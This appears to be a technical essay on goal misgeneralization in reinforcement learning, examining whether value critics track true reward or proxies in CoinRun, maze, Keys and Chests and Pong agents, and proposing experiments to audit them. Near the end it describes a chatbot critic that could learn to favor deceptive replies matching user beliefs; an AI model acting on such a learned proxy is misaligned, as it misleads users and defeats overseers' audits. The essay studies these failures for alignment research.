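
The key images show the end of a level with no coin in view. Only a coin earns reward, so an accurate value estimate there would be close to 0, compared with nearly 10 when the coin is a step or two away. The critic's estimates were about the same in both cases, as they would be for the earlier two-weight critic with all its weight on the wall. It is unclear from the paper whether the coin was absent from these levels or just off screen, but an agent that only runs right would be unlikely to collect it either way.

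Images from the middle of a level are harder to interpret. Suppose the end is 100 steps away and no coin is in view yet. Based on its training levels, a critic should predict about 9.05. If a coin then appears 20 steps ahead, a critic that assumes the agent will collect any coin it sees should raise its estimate to 9.80. But this agent often misses coins in the open. If it collected them 59% of the time, like the standard agent in the tests with several reward hypotheses, the accurate estimate would fall to about 5.8, because there would be no second coin at the end. One reasonable critic would therefore raise its estimate while another lowered it, so a flat average across mid-level images rules out less than it seems to. At the end of a level, both critics would predict nearly 10 with the coin and nearly 0 without it.

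The 950 images were split across several stages and two coin conditions, so each average used only some of them. A small effect of the coin could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a drop from nearly the highest possible value to nearly the lowest would have been hard to miss.

In training, the coin was always there and touching it ended the episode, so the critic had never seen the end of a level without a coin. The test therefore doesn't show that the critic was inaccurate on its training levels. But the claim being tested was that the critic would keep tracking the true reward in unfamiliar situations, and it failed to do so in this one.

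### Which pixels affected the estimate

In the second test, Langosco and colleagues looked for the features that led to the high estimates. They computed the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. They averaged each gradient map over the color channels, divided it by its largest value and blurred it. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin in both training and modified levels. Enemies and buzzsaws (spinning blades that kill the agent) sometimes stood out too.

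The researchers interpreted these maps cautiously, relying only on the size of the gradient because its sign was often hard to make sense of. Buzzsaws, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate. The researchers concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Another reason for caution is that a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a critic's estimate is $V = \min(10,\ 10x)$, where $x$ is the strength of its coin detector, and a clearly visible coin gives $x = 2$. The gradient is then zero because a slightly fainter coin would still give 10, but removing the coin would lower the estimate to 0. The first test is stronger evidence because it compared images with and without a coin.

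### An earlier reading of a CoinRun critic

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had found earlier, in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), that a CoinRun critic did respond to coins. They trained a PPO agent for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game, which differs slightly from the one in Procgen. The agent failed about one level in 200. Its value estimate and action scores came from the same final layer, so they also shared every layer before it.

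Their method avoids the problem with small changes. They split the network at a hidden layer, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. They then scaled the activity up from zero to its actual level and added up the gradient along the way:

$$\text{attribution} = \left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

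The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they divide the estimate's difference from a baseline among the parts of the layer. In the example with the saturated coin detector, the slope is 10 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 5. Multiplying by $x = 2$ attributes the full 10 to the coin.

A layer has too many parts to inspect one by one, so Hilton and colleagues used a standard factorization method to group its 32 channels into a few recurring patterns. They identified each pattern from the game images that activated it most. Some patterns responded to buzzsaws, others to enemies moving left, and one to coins. Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies.

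Hilton and colleagues explain why the critic might not value the coin, even though it appears to. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The totals are the same on ordinary levels. Attribution shows how this network divided the credit, but we can't tell from the training levels whether the same division would hold for a coin on its own.

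At one point, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved, yellow-brown background shape as a coin. This suggests that something that looked like a coin could raise the estimate. However, the shape was next to a wall, and the increase may have depended on both.

The coin detector had never been given an image with a coin in the left half, because the agent is always in the center of the screen and coins had always been ahead of it. If the critic doesn't react to a coin behind the agent, it might have failed to recognize the coin, rather than recognized it and given it no value.

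To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If $v$ is the direction of a feature in the layer's activity, multiplying the next layer's weights by $I - vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$ stops the later layers from receiving it. They did this for buzzsaws and, in a separate copy, for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

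| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies is unsurprising because enemies can turn around. The buzzsaw edit only partly worked. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed because of them on 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

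Hilton and colleagues found the two hazard features by analyzing the value estimate, but removing them also changed how the agent moved, so the policy and the critic relied on some of the same information about hazards. The researchers edited only those two features. Removing the coin feature would have been a useful comparison, because a drop in the value estimate with no change in the agent's route would suggest that only the critic was using it.

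There is some evidence that the policy wasn't pursuing coins. The researchers who had moved the coin also ran this published model on their modified levels, and it ignored the coin and ran right, much like their own agent. An auditor who took the positive attribution on ordinary levels as a sign that the agent was pursuing coins would have been wrong. When they applied the attribution method to levels with moved coins, the coin generally lost its positive attribution. The critic may have valued coins only in their usual place, but the change from the original game to the Procgen version may also have contributed.

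Readings like these seem to depend on varied training levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorized the time left. The features behind the estimate were mostly irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated what percentage of features made sense in networks trained on different numbers of levels. Their ratings ranged from about 4% to 53% for networks trained on 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% for those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between diversity and interpretability "highly unproven".

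### Through the end wall

The third test allowed the policy's goal and the critic's value estimates to diverge. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, had described the policy's proxy both as moving right and as reaching the far right end of the level. For the later version, the researchers made the end wall permeable to distinguish between these two proxies.

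The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and kept moving right through it each time. In the typical episode that Langosco and colleagues plotted, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. They reasoned that a policy consistent with this critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it after passing through. They concluded that the critic's proxy was "move to the wall" and the policy's was "move right".

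Suppose the critic's estimate is 10 at the wall and 7 beyond it. Standing still gives a TD error of $0.999 \times 10 - 10 = -0.01$, and passing through gives $0.999 \times 7 - 10$, or about −3. An agent that chose actions consistent with its critic's estimates would therefore strongly favor standing still.

The CoinRun policy doesn't use the critic's estimates when it chooses actions. During training, actions that led to unexpectedly high estimates tended to become more probable, but only in the situations the agent met on ordinary levels. At the end of those levels, the right action was to keep going right, which collected the coin and ended the episode. Neither output was trained on situations where the agent stood at the wall with nothing left to collect, so going through the wall isn't a malfunction in the policy. The test shows that the policy's behavior and the critic's estimates extend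 to new situations in different ways, which is the weak claim in the argument. The evidence for it is good, because a policy that often preferred to stop at the wall would almost certainly have done so at least once in 114 tries.

I would put less weight on the exact names of the two proxies.

No training image showed anything beyond the end wall, so the critic's lower estimates there might reflect unfamiliar images more than a judgment that the agent had passed the wall. The estimates would also peak just before the wall if the critic had learned to predict that the level was about to end. Likewise, the policy's apparent goal of moving right may only mean that nothing on the screen had ever been a reason to stop.

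### Why the two proxies might differ

Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive bias, and say the policy learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The wall was a proxy for the coin, and moving right was a proxy for reaching the wall. The phrase could suggest that the policy derived its proxy from the critic's, which the experiment doesn't show.

A likelier explanation is that the policy and the critic needed different information. The policy could complete a training level by moving right and avoiding hazards, so a feature that marked the end was of little use to it. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and the end wall was very useful for that. This fits Garcin and colleagues' finding that critics' features carry more information about what comes next, although they didn't study coins and walls.

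Langosco and colleagues add that such differences could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. That is possible, but their experiment isn't an example, because their critic had also learned a proxy. An example would need a critic whose estimate fell at the end of a level without a coin and a policy that ran there anyway. The agents trained with some randomly placed coins would have been good candidates, but the paper reports only their behavior, not their critics' estimates.

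### Later work

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of these three tests. *Goal Misgeneralization*, the website of a separate project, has selected videos of another CoinRun agent that also learned to go to the end of the level. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, mapped which parts of the CoinRun screen influenced five kinds of agent, but left the coin in its usual place and reported no value estimates.

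In the closest later study of a critic, *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. They changed only one part of a game state and compared the critic's estimates before and after.

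One achievement is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each state, one for each combination of having or lacking a diamond and having or lacking the pickaxe. They left out states where the agent already had the materials to make a pickaxe. The critic gave the version with both its highest estimate in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking. This critic's estimate depended on whether the agent could collect a diamond, not just on whether one was present.

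The Crafter critic had an advantage over the CoinRun critic. An agent in Crafter gets no reward for finding a diamond before it has the right pickaxe, so the training data can distinguish finding a diamond with the pickaxe from finding one without it. In CoinRun, no training level separated the coin from the wall.

Naderi and colleagues also found a cue that could mislead the critic. Like the CoinRun agent, this agent had no memory, and its critic seemed to estimate how many rewards were left from the items the agent was carrying. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of the pairs they tested. This is sensible in ordinary play, because a full inventory means the agent has already claimed many achievements. But the effect was strong enough to hide other effects. A state with stone and the pickaxe needed to mine it typically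 had a lower estimate than one with stone and no pickaxe.

In Crafter, the policy and the critic often seemed to agree. The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, which stops the game without a penalty. In 71.84% of these cases, the critic's estimate was negative just before the agent walked in, so ending the episode at zero was better than the predicted loss from continuing. In the remaining cases the estimate was not negative, so the agent may have walked in by accident, or its policy and critic may have disagreed. These situations were also familiar to the agent, unlike the far side of CoinRun's end wall.

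The same kind of edit would improve on the first CoinRun test. Erasing only the coin from one image taken at the end of a level would remove the differences between levels that make averages noisy. Erasing only the wall instead would show how much each contributes to the value estimate. Researchers could try this without training new agents, because Hilton and colleagues and Garcin and colleagues have released theirs, and Garcin and colleagues' set includes agents with separate torsos.

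## Critic evidence from mazes, Keys and Chests, and Pong

Langosco and colleagues also produced goal misgeneralization in two maze tasks and a game called Keys and Chests. They used PPO with a shared torso throughout, so each of these agents has a value head that could be read like the CoinRun critic, but they report critic readings only for CoinRun. Other researchers have since examined one of the maze agents closely, and a separate group looked for value estimates inside agents trained on Pong.

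### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze task, the agent is a mouse that sees the whole maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random inside progressively larger square regions in that corner. Agents trained on larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but location remained a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner is an imperfect proxy as soon as the region contains more than one square.

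The critic's value estimates in the maze would need careful interpretation because the discount factor was 0.999, as in CoinRun, so a single step barely changes the correct value. If the mouse is 20 steps from the cheese, a step toward it leads to a state worth about 9.82 and a step away leads to one worth about 9.80, assuming the mouse then goes straight to the cheese. Small errors in the critic could easily reverse that order. Removing the cheese would be a much stronger test because the correct value would then be 0, although every training maze contained cheese.

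### A yellow gem or a red line

In the second task, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze, so no position could serve as a proxy for it. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. The agent never received reward for a gem or a red line during training, and the reward signal fits "yellow things" as well as "lines". A critic would agree with the policy if it valued the gem more and disagree if it valued the red line more, but neither valuation would track the true reward better than the other. The task could still show whether the policy and value heads generalize alike.

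### Keys that are worth something

Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

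The critic's estimate could rise when a key appears even if the critic hadn't learned a proxy, because keys do lead to reward. With $K$ keys available and $C$ unopened chests, a competent agent can open $\min(K, C)$ chests. If each chest gives a reward of 1 and we ignore discounting, the value of the state is also $\min(K, C)$. The table compares this value with the estimate of a critic that only counts keys.

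| Keys | Chests | Correct value | Critic that counts keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The first two rows resemble training, where an extra key adds the full value of opening one more chest and both critics are correct. Training could never distinguish the two critics, because each opened chest removes one key and one chest, so keys stay scarcer than chests until the level ends. Adding a key to a level that already has too many would distinguish them. A correct estimate wouldn't rise, and for this agent it might fall slightly, since the agent would waste time fetching the key.

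In Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests, the agent collects colored keys to unlock the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time when nothing blocked its path to the gem. A critic would be right to assign value to progress through the keys on ordinary levels, but without the barriers, a correct value estimate for this agent would depend on the keys only because collecting them takes time.

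### Inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed study of any of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They took 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15, and focused on the 5×5 network. That network has 3.5 million parameters, and its policy and value heads are both linear layers on the same final features.

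This agent doesn't simply ignore cheese. Mini and colleagues ran it on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. They call this the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances helped predict when it would:

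- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these three distances was larger. A statistical model using all of them predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would get the cheese. The third distance is surprising, because an agent that cared only about discounted reward would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looked. Mini and colleagues suspect that this distance matters, but they are less confident about it than about the number of steps.

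They then looked for activations inside the network that tracked the cheese's location. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of these channels, the strongest activity followed the cheese when they moved it. To test whether the policy used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

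Setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 by hand often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze, as though there were cheese there. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

In another experiment, researchers recorded how the layer's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the mouse moved around. This made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese. Adding the change instead had no effect, which suggests that the edit mostly hides the cheese rather than adjusting a general desire for it.

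All of these edits act on the torso, before the network splits into its two heads, so they could change the value estimate as well as the actions. Mini and colleagues report only the effects on the actions.

### Comparing a value with a policy that depends on context

The maze results make it harder to judge whether the critic's value estimates match the policy's goal, because this policy has no single destination to compare with the state with the highest estimated value.

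Suppose the mouse is at a decision square and will never come back for the cheese if it heads for the corner. Ignoring discounting, an accurate critic would output 10 times the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese. That output might be 9 when the cheese is nearby and 2 when it is far away. A critic that assumed the mouse always collects visible cheese would output about 10 in both mazes. Allowing for a little error, either critic could produce a single reading of 9, so the researcher needs readings at many distances.

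Averages over many mazes can also mislead, so the critic and the policy have to be compared maze by maze. The policy reached the cheese in about 71% of mazes. If the critic also favored the path to the cheese in 71% of mazes, the two could still favor the same path in as few as 42% of mazes. If their choices were unrelated, they would favor the same path in 59% by chance.

The team behind the maze study planned such a comparison. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project and posts as TurnTrout, asked readers to forecast how often the policy's most likely action would lead to the neighboring state with the highest value estimate. He asked this for decision squares, all positions in test mazes, and positions inside the training region. One reader gave an 85% chance that the policy and value estimates would agree in this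 way at least 75% of the time at decision squares, and another gave 20%. The post contains only forecasts, and the later paper doesn't report the result.

Even a known rate of agreement would be hard to interpret. At a discount factor of 0.999, neighboring states differ so little in value that disagreement might reflect a different goal or just noise in the critic. The rate inside the training region would help, since it shows how often the heads disagree when the cheese and the corner are close together.

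### A layer that feeds the value head

*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a later post about the same maze network, comes close to examining the critic. It tests whether cheese affects the mouse only locally. In a 15×15 maze without walls, adding cheese changed the policy's actions near the cheese and left distant regions mostly unaffected. With no cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. It showed no clear direction in the middle of the maze, so "go to the corner" only roughly describes the proxy.

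The post also measures how much each layer's activity changes when cheese appears. The change was largest in the final shared layer when the mouse was next to the cheese, and much smaller when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The post suggests that this layer encodes the value of being near cheese, since the value head takes its input from it.

But the policy head takes its input from the same layer. If $h$ is the layer's activity and $w$ is the value head's weights, then adding cheese changes the estimate by

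$$\Delta V = w \cdot \Delta h.$$

The post measures the size of $\Delta h$ but not its direction. In a layer with two activations, $\Delta h = (3, 4)$ has size 5. If the value head's weights are $w = (4, -3)$, this change leaves the value estimate the same, but if they are $w = (3, 4)$, it raises the estimate by 25. A large change in the layer might therefore affect the actions, the value estimate or both. Multiplying the recorded changes by the value head's weights would show whether the value estimate changed in this network.

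### Looking for value inside Pong agents

Even when the policy and critic have separate networks, the policy's network may contain a value estimate of its own. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They thought a policy might need to represent value internally to choose its actions. To find this representation, they used probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activity.

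Their first method used no labels. Pong is zero-sum, so if a position is worth $v$ to one player, it is worth $-v$ to the other. They fed the network each position from both players' sides and trained the probe to give opposite outputs for the two views. An extra term in the loss discouraged the probe from outputting zero for every position.

This probe found value-like directions in the late layers of the critic, but only with certain choices of the extra term. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. The early layers of the networks had the same problem. This happens because the ball's position can satisfy the probe's requirement perfectly without measuring who is winning. For example, a feature that is +1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side reverses its sign when the players are switched.

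The second method trained probes to predict the value head's outputs, and they recovered value from the policy network. Because the labels came from the critic, this shows only that the policy's activity contains enough information to reproduce the critic's estimates, not that the policy uses that information to choose actions.

The critic was also a poor source of labels. Its estimates changed little until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe might do well just by detecting a missed ball. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration. They didn't measure how closely the probes matched either the critic or the actual returns, examine their agents with shared torsos, or thoroughly test a correction meant to remove the ball features. A commenter suggested moving the paddle to miss the ball by increasing amounts, to check whether the probe's output changed as an expected return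 should.

One of the researchers, Robert Klassert, had sketched a version for games with one player. It would train probes on the original policy and on copies with noise added to their actions. Two of its four proposed loss terms use the true rewards, which the same reader called "cheating". A third term rewards variation in the probe's outputs, so the probe can't give every state the same value. The fourth only requires the original policy to have a higher value than its noisy copies. This term is interesting for misgeneralizing agents because noise should make a policy worse at whatever it pursues, including a proxy. But the probe could also learn any other quantity that noise reduces, such as how directly the agent moves.

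### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the rewarded object and the proxy independently and record the outputs of both the policy head and the value head. The maze game suits this test well because the agent sees the whole maze in one image, which the researcher can edit square by square.

Each test maze would place the mouse at a fork, with the cheese at the end of one branch and the top-right corner at the end of the other. Each branch would be either 2 or 20 steps long. With a discount factor of 0.999, shortening the path to the cheese from 20 steps to 2 raises its value only from 9.81 to 9.99, so it would be better to train new agents with a factor of about 0.95. The two simplest critics would then give these estimates:

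| Steps to cheese | Steps to corner | Critic that follows the cheese | Critic that follows the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

For each maze, the researcher would record three things:

1. The value head's estimate at the fork.
2. The log-odds that the policy's first step is toward the cheese rather than the corner.
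3. The average return over perhaps 50 runs from the fork.

The average return is needed because an accurate forecast may match neither column. If the mouse always goes to the corner and stays there, the correct value is 0 in all four rows. Repeating the test over a few hundred layouts, with both straight and winding branches, would separate the effect of the number of steps from that of visual closeness.

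The strong claim is that the critic keeps tracking the reward while the policy pursues a proxy. If so, bringing the cheese closer should raise the value estimate by about 5.7, and bringing the corner closer should not change it, even though the policy still goes to the corner. If the estimate instead rises when the corner is closer, the critic has learned a proxy too, as in CoinRun.

The agents should be trained with cheese regions ranging from a single square to the whole maze, with several runs for each size and with both shared and separate torsos. Agents trained with cheese placed anywhere in the maze would test the method, since both the policy and value heads should follow the cheese. Intermediate sizes would show whether the critic switches from the corner to the cheese before the policy does, which might happen if the critic learns from failures that the policy can't yet learn from.

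Researchers could do part of this without new training. They could take the existing 5×5 network, edit the single activation that draws the mouse to an empty square, and record the value head's estimate as the mouse approaches that square. If the estimate rises, both heads are using the same cheese signal. If the mouse changes course but the estimate stays flat, the signal affects the actions and not the estimate. Removing the real cheese from the image would show whether the estimate depends on cheese at all.

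## Which algorithms let the policy and the value estimates diverge

The CoinRun, maze and Pong agents all learned with PPO, in which the policy selects actions without using the critic's value estimates. In other algorithms, actions depend more directly on value estimates. How strongly a value estimate indicates an agent's behavior can therefore depend on the algorithm that trained it.

In a simple example, several agents face the same fork and have the same estimated action values, Q(left) = 8 and Q(right) = 7.

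### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent has no separate policy. Its network estimates the value of every available action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The usual exception is that the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε to keep exploring (Wu, 2024, lecture slides for an MIT course). At the fork, the agent goes left every time, or 95% of the time if ε is 0.1. If a researcher edited Q(right) to 9, the agent would switch to going right.

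The agent's choice in a state therefore always matches its estimates for that state, but both can be wrong about the reward. A Q-learning agent trained on the original CoinRun levels might learn to give "right" the highest estimate wherever the coin was. It would run past the coin just as the PPO agent did, but a researcher could predict this from its estimates.

This agreement covers only comparisons between actions in the same state. Suppose the agent reaches a permeable end wall, where Q(right) = 10 and Q(stay) = 9.9, and the highest estimate on the far side is 7. The agent steps through because 10 is more than 9.9, even though its best estimate then falls from 10 to 7. In familiar states, training would remove this inconsistency, because it moves Q(right) toward the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. But the agent never crossed the wall during training. An auditor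 who plotted only the best estimate in each state would see a peak at the wall, as with the PPO agent, and might wrongly expect the agent to stay there.

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate also tends to overestimate that action's return, because an action is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates then averages 0.5.

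### DDPG, TD3 and SAC

Comparing every action is impractical when the action is a steering angle or a set of forces on a robot's joints. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 therefore train a separate policy, $\mu_\theta(s)$, to output a single action that the critic rates highly. The policy's parameters follow

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\big].$$

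The gradient used to update the policy is the product of two factors. The first is how the critic's estimate changes when the action changes slightly, and the second is how the action changes with the policy's parameters. After training, the policy can run without the critic, as in PPO.

Because the policy only follows the local slope, it can miss the best action even in familiar states. Suppose the fork is now a steering angle, with a peak of 8 toward the left, a peak of 7 toward the right and a dip between them. A policy that starts on the right climbs to 7 and stops there, since any small change would lower the estimate. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, define the shortfall as

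$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu(s)),$$

which is 1 in this example.

In a pendulum-balancing task with some actions disabled, a TD3 policy got stuck on a lower peak in its critic's value estimates. Another agent had three policies that each proposed an action, and its critic selected the proposal with the highest estimate. Removing two of the policies but keeping the critic sharply reduced performance. On the ordinary version of the pendulum task, where the estimates had a simpler shape, one policy was enough.

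Even a very accurate critic can push the policy in the wrong direction. If the true value of an action $a$ between −1 and 1 is $8 - a^2$, the best action is 0. A critic that outputs $8 - a^2 + 0.05\sin(40a)$ is never wrong by more than 0.05, but its slope can be wrong by 2, and it has false peaks across almost the whole range. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) stresses that a small TD error doesn't guarantee that the critic will guide the policy well. The paper bounds the error in the policy's update in terms of the error in the critic's slopes.

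Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which encourages exploration. With a few discrete actions, the ideal policy for a given critic is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how much randomness is worth. Wu (2023) gives the same formula, with $1/T$ as a multiplier, as a standard way to represent a policy. At temperature 1, the agent at the fork goes left 73% of the time. At 0.1 it almost always goes left, and at 10 it does so only 52% of the time. An auditor who saw this agent go right would need to know the temperature before treating that as a disagreement with the critic. SAC's value estimates also include the bonus for future randomness, so they aren't pure forecasts of reward.

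### When the policy makes poor use of a finished critic

Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior, shows that a policy can diverge from its critic. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) used methods that finish training the value function before they train the policy, so they could extract different policies from the same value function.

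One extraction method, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. Another adjusts the policy to raise the critic's estimate, as DDPG does, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. On one simulated walking task, AWR scored 99 and the DDPG-style method scored 191, averaged over different amounts of data. The DDPG-style method roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method.

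At the fork, AWR can produce a policy that contradicts its critic without any error in fitting. Suppose 95% of the recorded choices were "right" and $\alpha$ is 1. AWR then weights each "left" example $e$ (about 2.7) times as heavily as each "right" example, but there are 19 times as many "right" examples. The policy therefore goes right 87% of the time, even though the critic rates left higher.

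Park and colleagues also found that policies were often weakest in the states they reached on their own. They measured the policies' error relative to expert policies in three kinds of states: training states, held-out states from the same source, and states the agent reached while acting. When the agents continued learning by interaction, the error in many environments fell only in the states the agents reached themselves.

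They then tried using the critic at run time. After the policy chose an action, they shifted it slightly in the direction that raised the frozen critic's estimate:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

This improved performance on many of the eight tasks without any retraining, so the critic contained useful information that the policy wasn't using. The result is some evidence that a critic can generalize better than its policy. But the tasks didn't separate the reward from a proxy, so the improvement may reflect better skill at the same goal. If a critic had learned to value CoinRun's end wall, the same adjustment would steer the agent toward the wall.

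### A2C, PPO and REINFORCE

Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) resembles PPO but lacks its clipping. In both, the critic estimates only the values of states, so an auditor would have to calculate the 8 and the 7 by adding each step's reward to the discounted value estimate for the next state.

A PPO policy might go right 95% of the time at this fork, perhaps because its training included no similar fork. If the action values are correct, the state is worth $0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 7 = 7.05$ under this policy. The advantage is 0.95 for going left and −0.05 for going right. More training at the fork would gradually make left more likely, but nothing corrects the policy after training stops.

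REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, weights each action by the return that followed it. If going left returned 8 on average and going right returned 7, the policy would tend to learn to go left. But without a learned baseline, no part of the agent would be trained to predict either number. GRPO, which is used to train language models, also has no critic.

| Algorithm | Behavior at the fork | What a value reading is evidence of |
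|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Left, except when exploring | Which action the agent will take in this state |
| DDPG, TD3 | Left, or right if stuck on a lower peak | What training pushed the policy toward in the states it practiced |
| SAC at temperature 1 | Left 73% of the time if the policy fits the critic | The odds that the policy was trained to match |
| A2C, PPO | Possibly right 95% of the time | The return the critic predicts, which may not match the policy's goal |
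| REINFORCE without a learned baseline | Depends on past returns | There is no trained value output to read |

Agents that search while acting, such as AlphaZero, use a value function to score the positions that possible moves lead to, so their choices depend directly on those scores.

### Where an agent's values lie

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an agent's values are in its critic or its policy. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different algorithms in mind.

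In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, proposes that human values are largely the estimates of a critic in the brain, which rates the outcomes people imagine when they plan. Herd imagines aligning a similar AI by prompting it to think about human flourishing, then strengthening the connections from the concepts this activates to the critic. Herd says this would work only if the critic's estimates governed the AI's later plans and habits.

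*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a chatbot that meets this condition more explicitly. An actor proposes a reply, a model predicts the user's response, and a critic scores the result. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise, the actor tries again. The post says that current language models don't work this way.

With the same arrangement, the agent's choice at the fork would depend on the score it requires. Suppose the actor proposes "right" 95% of the time. If the agent accepts any action with a score of at least 6.5, it always accepts the first proposal and still goes right 95% of the time. If the threshold is 7.5, it rejects "right" every time and keeps going until the actor proposes "left", which takes 20 attempts on average. Even in an agent with a run-time critic, the actor can decide most of the behavior if the critic accepts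 nearly everything.

An agent whose values are in its critic may still have values its designers didn't want. The post considers whether the chatbot's critic would learn to value honesty, meaning replies that match what the chatbot's model represents as true. A critic that rewards replies matching what the *user* believes would be about as simple and would predict the user's approval better. The reward itself is flawed here, so a critic could track it closely and still favor deception.

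A commenter on Herd's post objected that heroin would strongly excite the brain's reward system, but that someone who avoids heroin doesn't prefer it. The commenter saw the avoidance as learned behavior stored in the actor, and thought the reward circuitry alone would lack that information. Herd replied that people avoid heroin largely because they foresee addiction and its consequences, and their critic gives those outcomes very low values.

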